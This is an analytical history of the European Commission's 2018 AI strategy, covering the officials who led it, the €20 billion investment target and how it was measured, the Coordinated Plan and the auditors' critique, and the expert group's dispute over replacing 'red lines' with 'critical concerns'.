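# The European Union's first AI strategy, 2018–2019, and the officials who led it

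## Who led EU AI policy in 2018 and what the April strategy set out to do

On 25 April 2018, the European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU), published the EU's first strategy on artificial intelligence (AI), a nineteen-page policy paper titled *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*. Jean-Claude Juncker was then the Commission's president, and three of its commissioners, Andrus Ansip, Mariya Gabriel and Carlos Moedas, spoke for it on AI. Roberto Viola, a senior official, ran DG CONNECT, the Commission department for digital policy. The strategy had three aims: to build up Europe's industrial capacity in AI and spread its use, to prepare people for the social and economic changes, and to create an ethical and legal framework for the technology. For the third aim, the Commission chose to begin with voluntary ethics guidelines and a review of existing rules, leaving new laws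 as an option for later.

### What the Commission could do alone

The strategy is a Communication, a Commission document that states policy and intentions but binds nobody. The Commission can publish one quickly because it needs no vote in the European Parliament and no consent from governments. The Commission also manages EU spending programmes, so it could direct money towards AI from the existing budget of Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme for 2014 to 2020. It can propose EU laws too, but the Parliament and the Council, where ministers of the member states sit, must pass them.

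Most of what an AI policy needs lay outside these powers. The strategy makes member states responsible for education and labour policy and leaves the Commission to "support" their efforts. Most of the money also had to come from elsewhere. The Commission planned to spend about €1.5 billion on AI research from 2018 to 2020. The blog post *Artificial Intelligence (Machine Learning) Ethics Guidelines for the European Union?* (2018) reproduces a Commission web page that calls this "only a small part" of all the investment. The Commission's target of €20 billion by the end of 2020 depended on governments and companies.

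### The four officials

Andrus Ansip, a former prime minister of Estonia, became the Commission's Vice-President for the Digital Single Market in 2014. The Digital Single Market was the Juncker Commission's project to remove barriers to digital trade and data flows between member states, and Ansip's remarks on AI follow from it in being mostly about data and money. In March 2018 he listed data, supercomputers and bold investment as essential, and added that "trust is a must" (European Commission, *Artificial intelligence*, press release of March 2018). When the strategy came out, he compared AI with the steam engine and electricity and called for the €20 billion (European Commission, *Artificial intelligence*, press release of 25 April 2018). The next day he discussed AI with the German economy minister (Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Energy, *Minister Altmaier talks with Commission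 Vice-President Ansip about artificial intelligence*, 2018). In June he met twelve philosophical and non-confessional organisations. According to the official report, he put access to data at the centre of the strategy and pointed to competition from China and the United States before turning to ethics and skills (European Commission, *High-Level Meeting with philosophical and non-confessional organisations*, 2018). Ansip left the Commission in mid-2019 and sat in the European Parliament until 2024.

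Mariya Gabriel, from Bulgaria, became Commissioner for Digital Economy and Society in July 2017. She presented the AI work to the press in April 2018 and often spoke about human control of AI. In September 2018 she wrote in *Artificial Intelligence, a digital, industrial and societal revolution*, published by the Brussels policy magazine The European Files, that Europe needed "humans in command at every step of the way" and that she hoped its guidelines would become a worldwide reference. Gabriel held the research and education portfolio in the next Commission until 2023, then served as Bulgaria's foreign minister until April 2024.

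Carlos Moedas, from Portugal, became Commissioner for Research, Science and Innovation in 2014, and his portfolio included the research programme that paid for much of the strategy. His documented statements on AI are fewer. In the March press release he asked how to back fast technological change with "a firm ethical position", and said the answer depended on what society Europeans wanted to live in. Moedas became mayor of Lisbon in October 2021 and was re-elected in October 2025.

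Roberto Viola, an Italian civil servant, had headed DG CONNECT since 2015. He had no portfolio of his own, but he explained the strategy to members of the European Parliament (MEPs) and answered their questions about new law. In an article on medicine in the same September issue of The European Files, he wrote that the Commission had spent about €200 million on AI and robotics for health, and argued that a human should always take the final decision. He also predicted that human doctors would not become redundant "at any point in the future", a much stronger claim than the policy needed. Viola was still director-general when the AI Act, the EU's binding law on AI, passed in 2024.

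These public statements don't show who drafted the strategy, who chose its figures or who first wanted guidelines ahead of law. The European Commission's *Boosting innovation in the Digital Single Market* indicates that the strategy came out of a meeting of the College of Commissioners, which takes its decisions collectively. The evidence is better on who ran the work afterwards. In June 2018, Viola's deputy chaired the first meeting of the outside experts who were to write the guidelines, and a member of Gabriel's cabinet addressed them, according to the European Commission's *Minutes of the High Level Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

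### From monitoring to a strategy

In May 2017, a year before the strategy, the European Commission promised very little on AI. In a short passage of its mid-term review of Digital Single Market policy, it said it wanted Europe in "a leading position", mentioned some robotics projects, and undertook to keep monitoring the opportunities and challenges. It had considered going further. A draft seen by the Brussels news service Agence Europe included a plan for a strategic vision on AI by the end of 2017 (*Commission reaffirms political vision for single digital market strategy*), but the published passage on AI had no such date.

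The heads of state and government revived the idea. They had met in Tallinn in September 2017 for a summit on digital policy. In its conclusions of 19 October, the European Council (2017), the body in which they sit, called for "a sense of urgency" about trends such as AI and blockchain, and invited the Commission to propose a European approach to AI by early 2018. In the same sentence it asked for a high level of data protection, digital rights and ethical standards, so the pairing of competitiveness with ethics was part of the leaders' request.

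On 9 March 2018 the Commission opened applications for a group of experts to draft ethics guidelines, and for a second group on liability. A draft of the strategy leaked around then. As described in Agence Europe's *No revolution expected for European artificial intelligence strategy*, it already had the final version's three areas of work, along with an "ethics charter" planned for early 2019.

On 10 April, at an event in Brussels called Digital Day, 24 of the 28 member states and Norway signed a declaration, *Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence*. They agreed to cooperate in three areas, which match those of the leaked draft, and on fourteen more specific points. The commitments were cautiously worded, with governments agreeing to "exchange views" on ethical and legal frameworks, "contribute" to a network of innovation centres and "consider" giving AI priority in research funding. The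 declaration included no funding figures. The signatories varied in rank, as Slovenia's deputy prime minister signed in person, while Italy and Austria had their deputy ambassadors to the EU sign.

Croatia, Cyprus, Greece and Romania did not sign that day. Agence Europe's *Declaration by EU28 and Norway to boost artificial intelligence* reports that a Commission official attributed the last three absences to procedure rather than real opposition. The European Commission's *EU Member States sign up to cooperate on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) records that Romania, Greece and Cyprus joined in May and Croatia in July, which supports the official's explanation.

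The legal scholar Christian Djeffal, in HIIG's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence the European Way* (2018), saw more significance in the AI declaration than most. He compared it with the European Coal and Steel Community of the 1950s, in which former enemies pooled two industries and cooperation then spread to other fields. The comparison is generous, because the coal and steel countries created an authority with powers of its own and the AI declaration did not. Djeffal himself noted that an agreement to exchange views on law and ethics left each country some leeway. In practice, the declaration gave the Commission political support. Gabriel told reporters that the Commission had received confirmation that its three areas matched what member states and citizens expected, and two weeks later the Commission cited the declaration in the strategy as a "strong political endorsement". The three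 areas were in the leaked draft before anyone signed, so the governments seem to have endorsed the outline of a plan more than they shaped it.

EU countries did not all want the same next step. Petitjean, in *Digital Day concludes with appeal for innovation*, reported that the Visegrad countries, a group of central European states, had written a joint paper calling for tests and experiments before any specific measure, legislative or not.

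### What the strategy covered

The Commission defined AI as systems that display intelligent behaviour by analysing their environment and acting, "with some degree of autonomy", to achieve specific goals. Such a system can be pure software, like a search engine or a voice assistant, or be built into a machine, like a drone or a self-driving car. The definition is very wide, and "intelligent behaviour" does little to explain intelligence. That hardly matters for a funding plan, but it would in a law, because companies would need to know which of their products the law covered.

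The strategy's first aim was to build capacity and increase the uptake of AI. The Commission rated European research as world-leading and was more worried about ordinary firms. In 2017 only a quarter of large EU companies and a tenth of small and medium-sized ones used big data analytics. The Commission planned to raise its research spending on AI by around 70%, support research centres and create an "AI-on-demand platform", a single point of access to data, computing power, tools and algorithms. It would also build on more than 400 Digital Innovation Hubs, local centres that advise companies on technology. In the Commission's example, experts from a hub visit a small maker of metal car parts, study its production process, consult AI specialists elsewhere in the network, then propose an improvement and carry it out, partly with EU money. New test sites would serve sectors such as healthcare,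 transport and farming.

Data was the other half of this aim, and here the Commission did propose legislation. A revised directive, put forward alongside the strategy, would open up more public-sector information for reuse, such as traffic, weather and business-register data. The Commission issued only guidance for privately held data.

The second aim was to prepare for social and economic change. The Commission wanted to give everyone basic digital skills, help workers whose jobs automation would transform or remove, and increase the number of AI specialists. It counted at least 350,000 vacancies for professionals in information and communication technology, and it expected AI to hit lower-skilled jobs harder than earlier digitisation had. National governments controlled the main policy tools, schools and social security, and the Commission's own measures were modest. It promised retraining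 schemes with support from the European Social Fund, an expert report on the labour market, and traineeships in digital skills for up to 6,000 students and recent graduates. It also intended to widen an existing fund for workers who lose their jobs when production moves abroad, so that it would cover automation too.

### Guidelines first, law in reserve

The third aim was an ethical and legal framework, and the central choice was to develop ethics guidelines "as a first step". The Commission would have outside stakeholders help draft them by the end of 2018, with regard to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. They were to cover topics including fairness, safety, the future of work, social inclusion and the transparency of algorithms. Meanwhile the Commission would monitor developments and "if necessary, review existing legal frameworks".

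Part of that review, on safety and liability, had already begun. The main text is the Product Liability Directive of 1985, which requires producers to compensate consumers harmed by a defective product, even if the producer was not careless, provided the defect can be proven. With AI, it can be hard to establish what the defect was and who is liable, because an advanced robot may act in ways nobody envisaged when it first went into operation, and its behaviour may depend on parts, software and data from several suppliers. The Commission published a first assessment of these problems alongside the strategy. By mid-2019 it would add guidance on interpreting the directive and a report on gaps in the safety and liability rules for AI, robotics and connected devices. It had also found that some provisions of its Machinery Directive did not explicitly address certain aspects of the new technologies,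 and would examine whether that called for legislation.

To justify this order, the Commission first pointed to existing law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, was to apply from 25 May 2018, a month after the strategy. It gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to purely automated decisions, and a right to meaningful information about the logic behind such decisions. Product safety rules already covered the foreseeable misuse of products as well as their intended use. Guidelines would therefore add to existing duties. The Commission also thought too little was known about AI. It wrote that many debates rested on "opinions, hearsay and assumptions", and that experiments would let policymakers gain experience before they devised suitable legal frameworks. Self-regulation could supply "a first set of benchmarks" in the meantime, but public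 authorities still had to make sure that the rules for AI respected fundamental rights.

This is a reasonable argument for not writing a general AI law in April 2018, but a weaker one for guidelines, which give an injured or wrongly rejected person no claim against anyone. The Commission left open the option of new law if "necessary", but did not set out what evidence would make it so.

On 16 May, Viola told the Parliament's industry committee that his department planned no AI legislation before the Juncker Commission's term ended in autumn 2019 (Petitjean, *Roberto Viola defends Commission's strategy on artificial intelligence to MEPs*). Timing was probably a factor, although neither the strategy nor Viola's reported remarks give it as a reason. A proposal in mid-2018 would have had about a year before the European elections, and the Commission was still pressing the Parliament and the Council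 to finish its pending digital laws.

### First reactions

Agence Europe's *Commission paves way forward for artificial intelligence* reported a fairly good reception for the strategy from the technology industry group ITI, the employers' federation BusinessEurope, the accountancy body ACCA and the trade union confederation ETUC. Business had reason to be pleased with the order of steps, since BusinessEurope had argued a year earlier, in *The digital single market* (2017), that not every technological advance needs legislation. Dita Charanzová, a liberal Czech MEP, similarly asked for "basic guidelines, not laws" in the September magazine, arguing that nobody could foresee the problems of such a fast-moving field.

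Lawyers and privacy specialists noticed how much the Commission had left open. The law firm Covington, in *European Commission Publishes Communication on Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018), read the strategy as a commitment to "(re)considering" legislation and soft law. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank on data policy, summarized it in *European Commission’s Strategy for AI, explained* as concrete research funding, clear social goals and "more thinking about everything else".

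BEUC, the European consumer organisation, dissented most clearly, calling for more concrete action on liability and safety. To explain why, its deputy head, Ursula Pachl, described a case in September that she said was already happening, in which a bank refuses a loan because a machine has rated the applicant from a profile built on vast amounts of data, and no human checks or explains the result. The Commission could answer that the GDPR now dealt with exactly this. Pachl, who warned that technological revolutions do not wait, still wanted an action plan for consumers and "the right rules".

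## The €20 billion target and the plan agreed with member states

The April strategy called for governments, companies and the EU to invest a total of €20 billion in AI by the end of 2020, and more than €20 billion a year over the following decade. Most of this money had to come from governments and companies, so the Commission also proposed to draw up a joint plan with the member states before the end of 2018.

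The target reflected a worry that Europe had fallen behind in private investment in AI. The European Commission quoted estimates by the consultancy McKinsey that private investment in 2016 was €2.4–3.2 billion in Europe, €6.5–9.7 billion in Asia and €12.1–18.6 billion in North America.

### How the Commission arrived at €20 billion

The Commission started from an estimate that the EU had spent €4–5 billion of public and private money on AI research and development in 2017. About 13% of the Commission's own research budget for information and communication technology (ICT) had gone to AI since 2014. To get the 2017 figure, it assumed that governments and companies put a similar share of their ICT research into AI. The assumption is shaky, because a public funder with a large robotics programme may favour AI much more than a telecoms company does. An error in the companies' share would change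 the estimate a lot, since they accounted for around €4 billion of the total.

The EU itself planned to contribute €1.5 billion from 2018 to 2020. The Commission had invested about €1.1 billion in AI through Horizon 2020 from 2014 to 2017, and it called the new sum an increase of "around 70%". These rounded figures give a rise of about 82% in the annual average, from €275 million to €500 million. Rounding could explain the difference, since €1.15 billion followed by €1.45 billion would give a rise of 68%. In December the Commission described the same 70% as an increase on the period 2014–2017, without mentioning annual averages, although the increase between the two totals is only 36%.

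The Commission wrote that if member states and the private sector made "similar investment efforts", total investment would grow to around €7 billion a year, or more than €20 billion by the end of 2020. It did not show its calculation, but adding 70% to €4 billion gives €6.8 billion, and three years at €7 billion come to €21 billion. The target therefore looks like the Commission's own budget increase applied to the whole economy. The calculation does not account for what companies planned to spend or what it would cost to catch up with North America.

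The target was also steep. It required an average of €7 billion a year over three years from 2018, 40–75% more than was spent in 2017, and a third of the first year had already passed when the strategy came out. The Commission identified €1.5 billion of its own, €2.5 billion that it expected from existing partnerships with industry, and at least €500 million from an EU investment fund. The other €15 billion or so had no identified source, apart from examples such as France's announcement of €1.5 billion over five years.

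The Commission did not explain how it arrived at €20 billion a year after 2020, nearly three times the rate it hoped to reach by then. In April 2018, its figure of €7 billion a year had included private investment. The European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), published that December, uses the same figure for public investment alone, apparently as the public share of the later €20 billion a year.

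### Negotiating the Coordinated Plan

The EU's heads of state and government endorsed the idea of a joint plan in June 2018. Between June and November, officials from the member states, Norway and Switzerland met the Commission several times in an existing group on digitising industry. Ministers also discussed AI in the Council, under Austria's presidency. The Commission published the plan on 7 December, attached to a short Communication. The plan was to be "rolling", with an annual review, and its first edition mostly covered 2019 and 2020.

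The negotiators grouped their joint actions under four headings: investment, data, talent and trust. The investment actions were the most detailed. Under the European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the EU would provide around €390 million in 2019 and 2020 for platforms and large pilot projects in areas such as energy, farming and connected driving. The Commission expected member states to add almost €200 million and companies €550 million. It also planned €50 million for networks of research centres and an initial €100 million for start-ups in AI and blockchain. A group of chief executives and heads of research institutes would write a common research agenda. After 2020 the Commission wanted to spend €1.5 billion on large test sites and to encourage governments to double that.

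The plan called for common European "data spaces", pools of compatible data that companies and public bodies could use across borders. One example was a database of anonymised health images donated by patients, at first covering the most common cancers. The actions on talent were more modest, with governments exchanging advice on retraining workers and keeping AI specialists in Europe, and the Commission supporting doctoral programmes. To build trust, the plan relied mainly on work already under way on the ethics guidelines and the review of safety and liability rules.

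The plan's main request was for every member state to have a national AI strategy by mid-2019, including investment levels and implementation measures. Five had one in December 2018: Finland, France, Germany, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The plan only "encouraged" governments to do this. They could add AI to a broader digital strategy instead, and each could decide the form and contents.

The plan contained no national spending quotas, which the Commission had no power to impose. The Commission also didn't publish an indicative breakdown of who would pay for the €20 billion, so there was no share against which to judge each government's spending. The one provision that might have helped was for the Commission and the member states to agree on investment measures and benchmarks in 2019, and then check progress every year.

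Governments were slow to respond. Ten had published strategies by June 2019, including the five that already had one, according to *EU:s ambitioner i fråga om artificiell intelligens* (2024), the Swedish edition of a report by the European Court of Auditors, the EU's independent auditor. In mid-2023 Bulgaria, Croatia, Greece and Romania still had none. Planned spending also varied widely. Germany set aside €3 billion for 2019–2025 and added €2 billion in 2020, but only nine of the twenty national authorities that answered the Court's survey reported a multi-year target for public spending on AI.

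The Commission and the member states revised the plan once, in 2021. The new version added seven priority sectors, among them health, farming and the environment, and around €7 billion of EU money for 2021–2027. It kept the target of €20 billion a year.

### Was the target met?

The best available figures come from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. Evas, Sipinen and colleagues (2022), in *AI Watch*, estimated that the 27 member states invested between €12.7 billion and €16 billion in AI in 2020, and that investment grew by 43–51% in 2019 and 20–28% in 2020. The 2018 and 2019 rows below, and the totals for the target period, are calculated from these estimates.

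| Year | Lower estimate (€ billion) | Upper estimate (€ billion) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 7.4 | 8.2 |
| 2019 | 10.6 | 12.5 |
| 2020 | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| Total | 30.7 | 36.7 |

By this count, the EU easily passed €20 billion, and the Court of Auditors accepted that the EU had exceeded its target. Belga News Agency's *EU lags behind leading nations in AI investments* also reported that the EU had met the target.

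The researchers counted far more than the Commission had in its baseline. In April 2018 the Commission gave a figure for research and development, then aimed to increase "this investment" to €20 billion. EUbusiness, reporting on the plan that December, also described the €20 billion as money for research and innovation. In the 2022 estimate, research and development makes up only 30% of the total. Another 34% is for skills, mostly the pay of ICT specialists and university teachers. Software, hardware and telecoms equipment make up 29%, and the remaining 7% is for assets such as brands, product design and ways of organising a company.

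Nepelski and Sobolewski, who designed the wide count, argued in *Estimating investments in General Purpose Technologies* (2020) that AI resembles earlier general-purpose technologies, whose value comes mostly from modernising the rest of the economy. A factory that buys an AI system gets little from it without trained staff and reorganised work, so spending on those things is part of the investment. The wide count therefore makes economic sense, but it can't show whether the EU reached a target whose starting figure came from a much narrower count. By the wide count, the EU was already investing €7.4–8.2 billion in 2018. Three years at that level would have come to €22–25 billion, so the EU would have met the target without any growth.

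Spending on research and development alone appears to have fallen well short of €20 billion. In the upper estimate for 2020, companies spent €3.8 billion on it and the public sector just under €1 billion. The sum, about €4.8 billion, is within the Commission's range for 2017. Three years at the 2020 level would have come to about €14 billion, and the true total was probably lower, since the researchers estimated that this spending grew by almost €0.9 billion between 2019 and 2020. A breakdown in an annex to the same study puts the share of research and development at 22% instead of 30%, which would mean only about €3.5 billion in 2020.

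The 2017 and 2020 figures rest on different methods, so they do not show that European AI research stood still. For 2017 the Commission applied its 13% share to ICT research. For 2020 Evas and colleagues multiplied all research and development spending by AI's share of each country's patents and scientific publications. The 2017 figure also included the United Kingdom, which left the EU in January 2020. Adding British research and development, about €0.5 billion in 2020, would bring three years at that level to around €16 billion, still below the target.

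The wide count also has problems, because it estimates what companies spent on AI instead of adding up their actual spending. For equipment and software, the researchers multiplied all such spending in the economy by 1.31%, AI's share of ICT patents worldwide, so a country that buys more ordinary computers appears to invest more in AI. Ireland ranks third in the EU with slightly over €2 billion, which Evas and colleagues link to multinationals moving assets and sales proceeds to their Irish subsidiaries. Three of the study's six authors worked at DG CONNECT, so the department was partly measuring its own policy.

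Estimates for the same year have also changed a lot. The Joint Research Centre's *AI Watch* (2021) put investment in 2019 at €7.9–9 billion, with only 10% of it in research and development. A year later, the centre's figures implied €10.6–12.5 billion for 2019. One reason is that the later edition used scientific publications as well as patents to estimate AI research, rather than patents alone. On the wide count, even the lower series would probably have passed €20 billion over three years, but the revision suggests treating any single figure as a rough guide.

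The Commission never settled whether the target covered all spending connected with AI or only research and development. The EU very likely met the broader target and very likely missed the narrower one, which is the more natural reading of the April text.

### What the auditors found

The Court of Auditors examined how the Commission coordinated the plans of 2018 and 2021 and how it spent EU research money on AI from 2014 to 2022. The audit did not cover the content of the AI Act or the measures on skills. The Court reviewed internal documents, surveyed national authorities and looked closely at ten finished research projects.

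The auditors had some praise for the plans, which covered the topics that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, recommends for AI policy and resembled American and British plans. EU research funding also grew roughly as promised. Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024) reported that the Commission came close to its €1.5 billion target for 2018–2020, then fell €600 million short of the €2 billion planned for 2021–2022 because the next research programme started late. The Commission disputed the shortfall, saying it had mobilised over €3 billion in those two years from its research and digital programmes.

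The European Court of Auditors was most critical of the targets and the coordination. It found no documented assessment to justify the €20 billion or its division between public and private money, and no agreed way to measure it. The Commission had not collected data on national needs before it wrote the plan. In a press release, the Court said that coordination with member states had had only "limited effects". The national officials' group was the only body that coordinated the plan, and it had no high-level mandate. From 2018 to 2022 it hardly discussed research priorities, although research received most of the public money. The promised annual reviews did not take place. The Commission wrote one internal progress report, in 2022, which left out its own investment figures and the actions it had recommended to governments.

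Some practical measures were also late. In April 2018 the Commission had promised a support centre to help companies and public bodies share data. When the auditors looked for it, they found an inactive blog and a new website under construction.

The finding that received most attention was the gap between American and European investment, which grew from about €4 billion in 2018 to over €10 billion in 2020. Evas and colleagues left most spending on skills out of this comparison because the American data were missing. The gap grew because both the United States and the EU more than doubled their spending, but the ratio hardly changed. The United States invested 1.9 times as much as the EU in 2018 and just under twice as much in 2020. The gap is wider in venture capital, which investors record deal by deal. Science|Business cited OECD figures for 2023 of €55 billion in the United States, €18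 billion in China and €8 billion in the EU.

In its official reply, the European Commission wrote that the 2018 plan had evidently succeeded, since 23 member states had adopted national strategies, even if some were late. The number is right, but it isn't strong evidence for the plan. Four of the 23 already had a strategy in December 2018, and the Commission itself listed twelve more as working on one. The talks may have prompted some of those twelve, but only seven countries started afterwards. The number of strategies also doesn't address the Court's main complaint, which was that nobody knew how much each government would contribute.

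The Court therefore recommended agreeing on national investment targets. The Commission refused, arguing that they would fragment the market and push every government towards the same fashionable areas, such as generative AI, and that expensive computing power is better bought together. This is a fair argument against rigid quotas but a less convincing one against voluntary pledges, and the Court pointed out that EU climate policy already had a framework for matching national contributions to a common goal. The Commission also rejected AI-specific performance targets and a system for tracking AI spending across the whole EU budget, because of the extra paperwork. It agreed to reassess the overall target by mid-2025 and to monitor the plan regularly from that year.

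### What replaced the 2018 target

By 2024 the Commission had conceded, in its reply to the auditors, that the 2018 target "can no longer serve as a benchmark" after the surge of investment in generative AI. In the Council of the European Union's *Council Conclusions on the European Court of Auditors' Special Report No 08/2024* (2024), national finance and economy ministers agreed and asked for "well-founded, future-proof" targets and a new version of the plan. They also sided with the Commission against prescriptive national targets, which is unsurprising, since their own budgets would have had to fund them.

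The Commission turned to the OECD for monitoring. The Joint Research Centre's mandate to supply methods and data had covered only 2019 to 2021, which left the Commission without comparable figures for the next two years. The Commission and the OECD would now track national strategies, public and private investment, and companies' use of AI. In 2022 the EU had also adopted a goal, which the Court describes as 75% of companies using AI by 2030, compared with 8% in 2021. Progress towards this goal is easier to check than an investment total, because Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, surveys companies directly.

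At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced InvestAI, an initiative to mobilise €200 billion for AI in Europe. Companies and investors had pledged about €150 billion of this over five years. The other €50 billion was to come from the EU's side and included a €20 billion fund for very large computing centres. The total is ten times the first target of 2018 and equals ten years of investment at the old rate of €20 billion a year.

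## How the expert group was chosen and why it split over red lines

In June 2018 the Commission appointed 52 outside experts to the High-Level Expert Group on AI. The group worked on the ethics guidelines promised in the April strategy while officials negotiated the Coordinated Plan that year, and its "Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI" came out on 8 April 2019. The members disagreed about whether to draw "red lines", which meant declaring some uses of AI unacceptable without exception, and about whether to warn of risks from much more advanced AI. Two of them later said that industry members had weakened the text.

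### Selecting the members

The European Commission's *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members*, issued in March 2018, provided for a group of up to 30. People could apply as independent individuals or as representatives of a shared interest, and organisations could apply in their own name. Applicants needed experience in AI or a related field, such as law, ethics, consumer protection or economics. The work was unpaid. According to the Commission's *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018), it received nearly 500 applications and appointed 52 members instead of 30. AlgorithmWatch, a German organisation that studies automated decisions and was a member until October 2018, counted 30 men and 22 women.

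The call gave Roberto Viola, the director-general of DG CONNECT, the power to appoint the group. But the European Commission's *AI HLEG Meeting* (2018), the slides for a meeting in Helsinki that October, credits Mariya Gabriel and Andrus Ansip, saying that she "set up & nominated" the group together with him. Both may be right if Viola formally appointed people the commissioners had approved, though neither document shows who chose each member.

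The call also provided for the group to recommend its own chair. But at the first meeting on 27 June, before the members had worked together, Viola's deputy announced the appointment of Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a Finnish executive (European Commission, *Minutes of the 1st Meeting*, 2018). The group had two documents to write. Nozha Boujemaa led the work on the ethics guidelines, and Barry O'Sullivan led the work on the policy and investment recommendations, which were due in mid-2019. Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer at DG CONNECT, coordinated the group and collected its drafts.

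On the day it appointed the experts, the Commission opened the European AI Alliance, an online forum that anyone could join. The experts were to steer its discussions and use it to gather opinions on their drafts. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) reports that the forum had 1,000 members by the first meeting and over 3,500 by August 2019.

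### How strong industry was

In *No red lines*, published in English by AlgorithmWatch, the journalists Klöver and Fanta counted 23 members of the expert group from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM, or 26 with trade associations. They also counted ten organisations that defend consumers or civil rights, and only four ethicists.

*Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission* (2022) also gives the figure of 23. In it, Thierry Breton, then the commissioner for the internal market, told the Parliament that the group had ended with 50 members: 23 from industry, 17 from academia and ten from civil society and public authorities. His breakdown has no separate category for trade associations, so it doesn't show whether industry had 23 seats or 26. Klöver and Fanta's count of ten consumer and civil rights organisations looks too high, because four of the ten in Breton's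 last category came from public authorities. The Commission had replaced departing members with similar people where it could, so the original ten probably included public bodies too.

Industry therefore held between 44% and 50% of the original seats, making it the largest bloc by some way, but not a majority. Ursula Pachl, a member from the consumer organisation BEUC, told Klöver and Fanta that the group was "too industry-dominated". She pointed out that the software company SAP was linked to the group through its own AI expert, the lobby association DigitalEurope and Ala-Pietilä, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. The group had no academic specialist in data protection.

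Breton explained that the group included so many companies because it had to advise on investment as well as ethics, and the Commission wanted firms of different sizes from different sectors. Smuha adds that companies' practical experience mattered because they would be the ones applying the voluntary guidelines. These are good reasons to consult companies but weaker reasons to give the same people both jobs, since a firm recruited partly for its views on investment then had an equal say on which uses of AI were wrong. The Commission already had a separate advisory body of academics, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, and the experts used its statement on AI as their first input. A small group of that kind could have drawn sharper limits, but it would have known less about how to build them into software.

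Members who sat as independent individuals had to declare their interests, and Breton said that the Commission had scrutinised the declarations. *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* reports that the Commission refused to release them because they contained personal data, so outsiders can't check his claim. The same article points out that Access Now, a digital rights organisation and group member that criticised industry's dominance and pushed for red lines, also received money from technology companies.

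### Nine months of drafting

The Commission had first wanted draft guidelines by the summer of 2018, but that became impossible when it did not appoint the experts until June. It then asked for a draft by the end of the year and the final text by March 2019. In Helsinki the group divided the guidelines among pairs of members, with deadlines on 21 October, 16 November and 3 December. In its slides, the Commission offered members a "help-line" for fact-finding, staffed by McKinsey, Accenture and others.

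The group published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) on 18 December. A six-week consultation brought in more than 500 comments, and officials from the member states gave their views in January. Smuha describes several changes that followed. Commenters asked what to do when two principles conflict, so the group added a section on trade-offs. They also found the phrase "made in Europe" too narrow and argued that the guidelines should cover any AI used in Europe, wherever it was built. Many complained that the draft mixed up ethics and law. A small "legal task force" of group members reviewed the text, and the final version treats being lawful and being ethical as separate conditions.

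One of the draft's five principles, beneficence or "do good", is missing from the final four. Smuha lists it among the most controversial points but does not say who opposed it.

People inside and outside the group criticised the timetable. Smuha compares it with a Commission expert group on digital change and labour markets, which also had nine months but had only nine members and did not have to write two reports. The AI experts met nine times in person before adopting the guidelines. They had planned to test the assessment list, the questions an organisation uses to check its own system, on a few real cases before publishing it. They ran out of time, and the Commission agreed to a trial after publication instead.

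The deadline also delayed the group's advice on new laws. Klöver and Fanta report that the group suspended that discussion in November 2018 because it feared it would not finish the guidelines in time. Pachl was leading the discussion with Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DigitalEurope, who saw little need for stricter rules. Because the group hurried, the EU published its guidelines a month before the OECD adopted its own AI principles. The OECD also used the term "trustworthy AI", and some experts had worked on both texts.

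### From red lines to "critical concerns"

The idea of limits came up at the first meeting, where members raised concerns about particular uses of AI, such as military systems. By October, "Red Lines" was one of the four planned parts of the guidelines. The group assigned it to Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando. On 8 November their subgroup still had a room and a three-hour slot on the European Commission's agenda. The first public draft, released less than six weeks later, instead had a section headed "Critical concerns raised by AI", so the change happened inside the group.

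Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that he and his colleague had held several workshops and marked out a number of forbidden areas. His examples were research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring as practised in China, automated identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that operate in disguise. The draft covers all four subjects, so the group mainly weakened the red lines rather than removing them. On scoring, the group wrote that large-scale moral rating of citizens by public authorities endangers their freedom, "especially" when it is disproportionate or not in accordance with fundamental rights, which leaves room for proportionate scoring. On weapons, it warned of an uncontrollable arms race but also noted that such weapons could reduce collateral damage, for instance by sparing children.

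One flat prohibition remained, in an earlier passage on citizens' rights: "Citizens should never be subject to systematic scoring by government." The members said they had not agreed on how far the listed uses raised concerns, and asked the public for comments. In the final text, the concerns moved from the first chapter to a closing section of examples, next to the benefits of AI.

It is less certain who removed the red lines. Metzinger said the group's many industry representatives had pushed to erase the term from the whole document. Pachl gave a similar account and named Bonefeld-Dahl, whose association represented Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft among others. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta. The Dukakis Institute's *Tech Companies Shaping the Rules Governing AI*, a repost of an article by Tom Simonite of WIRED, reports her view that the group's work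 had been balanced and that Europe needed to avoid both misuse of AI and a halt to innovation. Simonite also found a public comment on the draft in which Microsoft's Cornelia Kutterer wrote that the group had "taken the right approach" in choosing "concerns" over "red lines".

Microsoft's comment shows that a large company liked the result, but it came after the change and can't show who caused it. The evidence on who caused it comes from two participants, who agree with each other and were both on the losing side. Their account is plausible and fits the slides and agendas, but these papers don't record who objected to what. Industry wasn't completely united either, since Bergmann worked for a company himself. Smuha writes that disagreements often cut across the interest groups, but her examples are the long-term risks and the principle of beneficence, so this doesn't answer Metzinger's claim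 about the red lines.

The rules of procedure help to explain the outcome. The group was to adopt its documents by consensus, and to vote by simple majority only if that failed. Smuha defends consensus, arguing that it kept any interest group from imposing its views on the others. But it also let a determined minority hold out against strong wording, and 52 people can agree much more easily to call something a "concern" than to prohibit it. A vote might not have saved the red lines either, because passing them would have taken 27 of the 52 members, and 26 industry members voting together could have blocked them.

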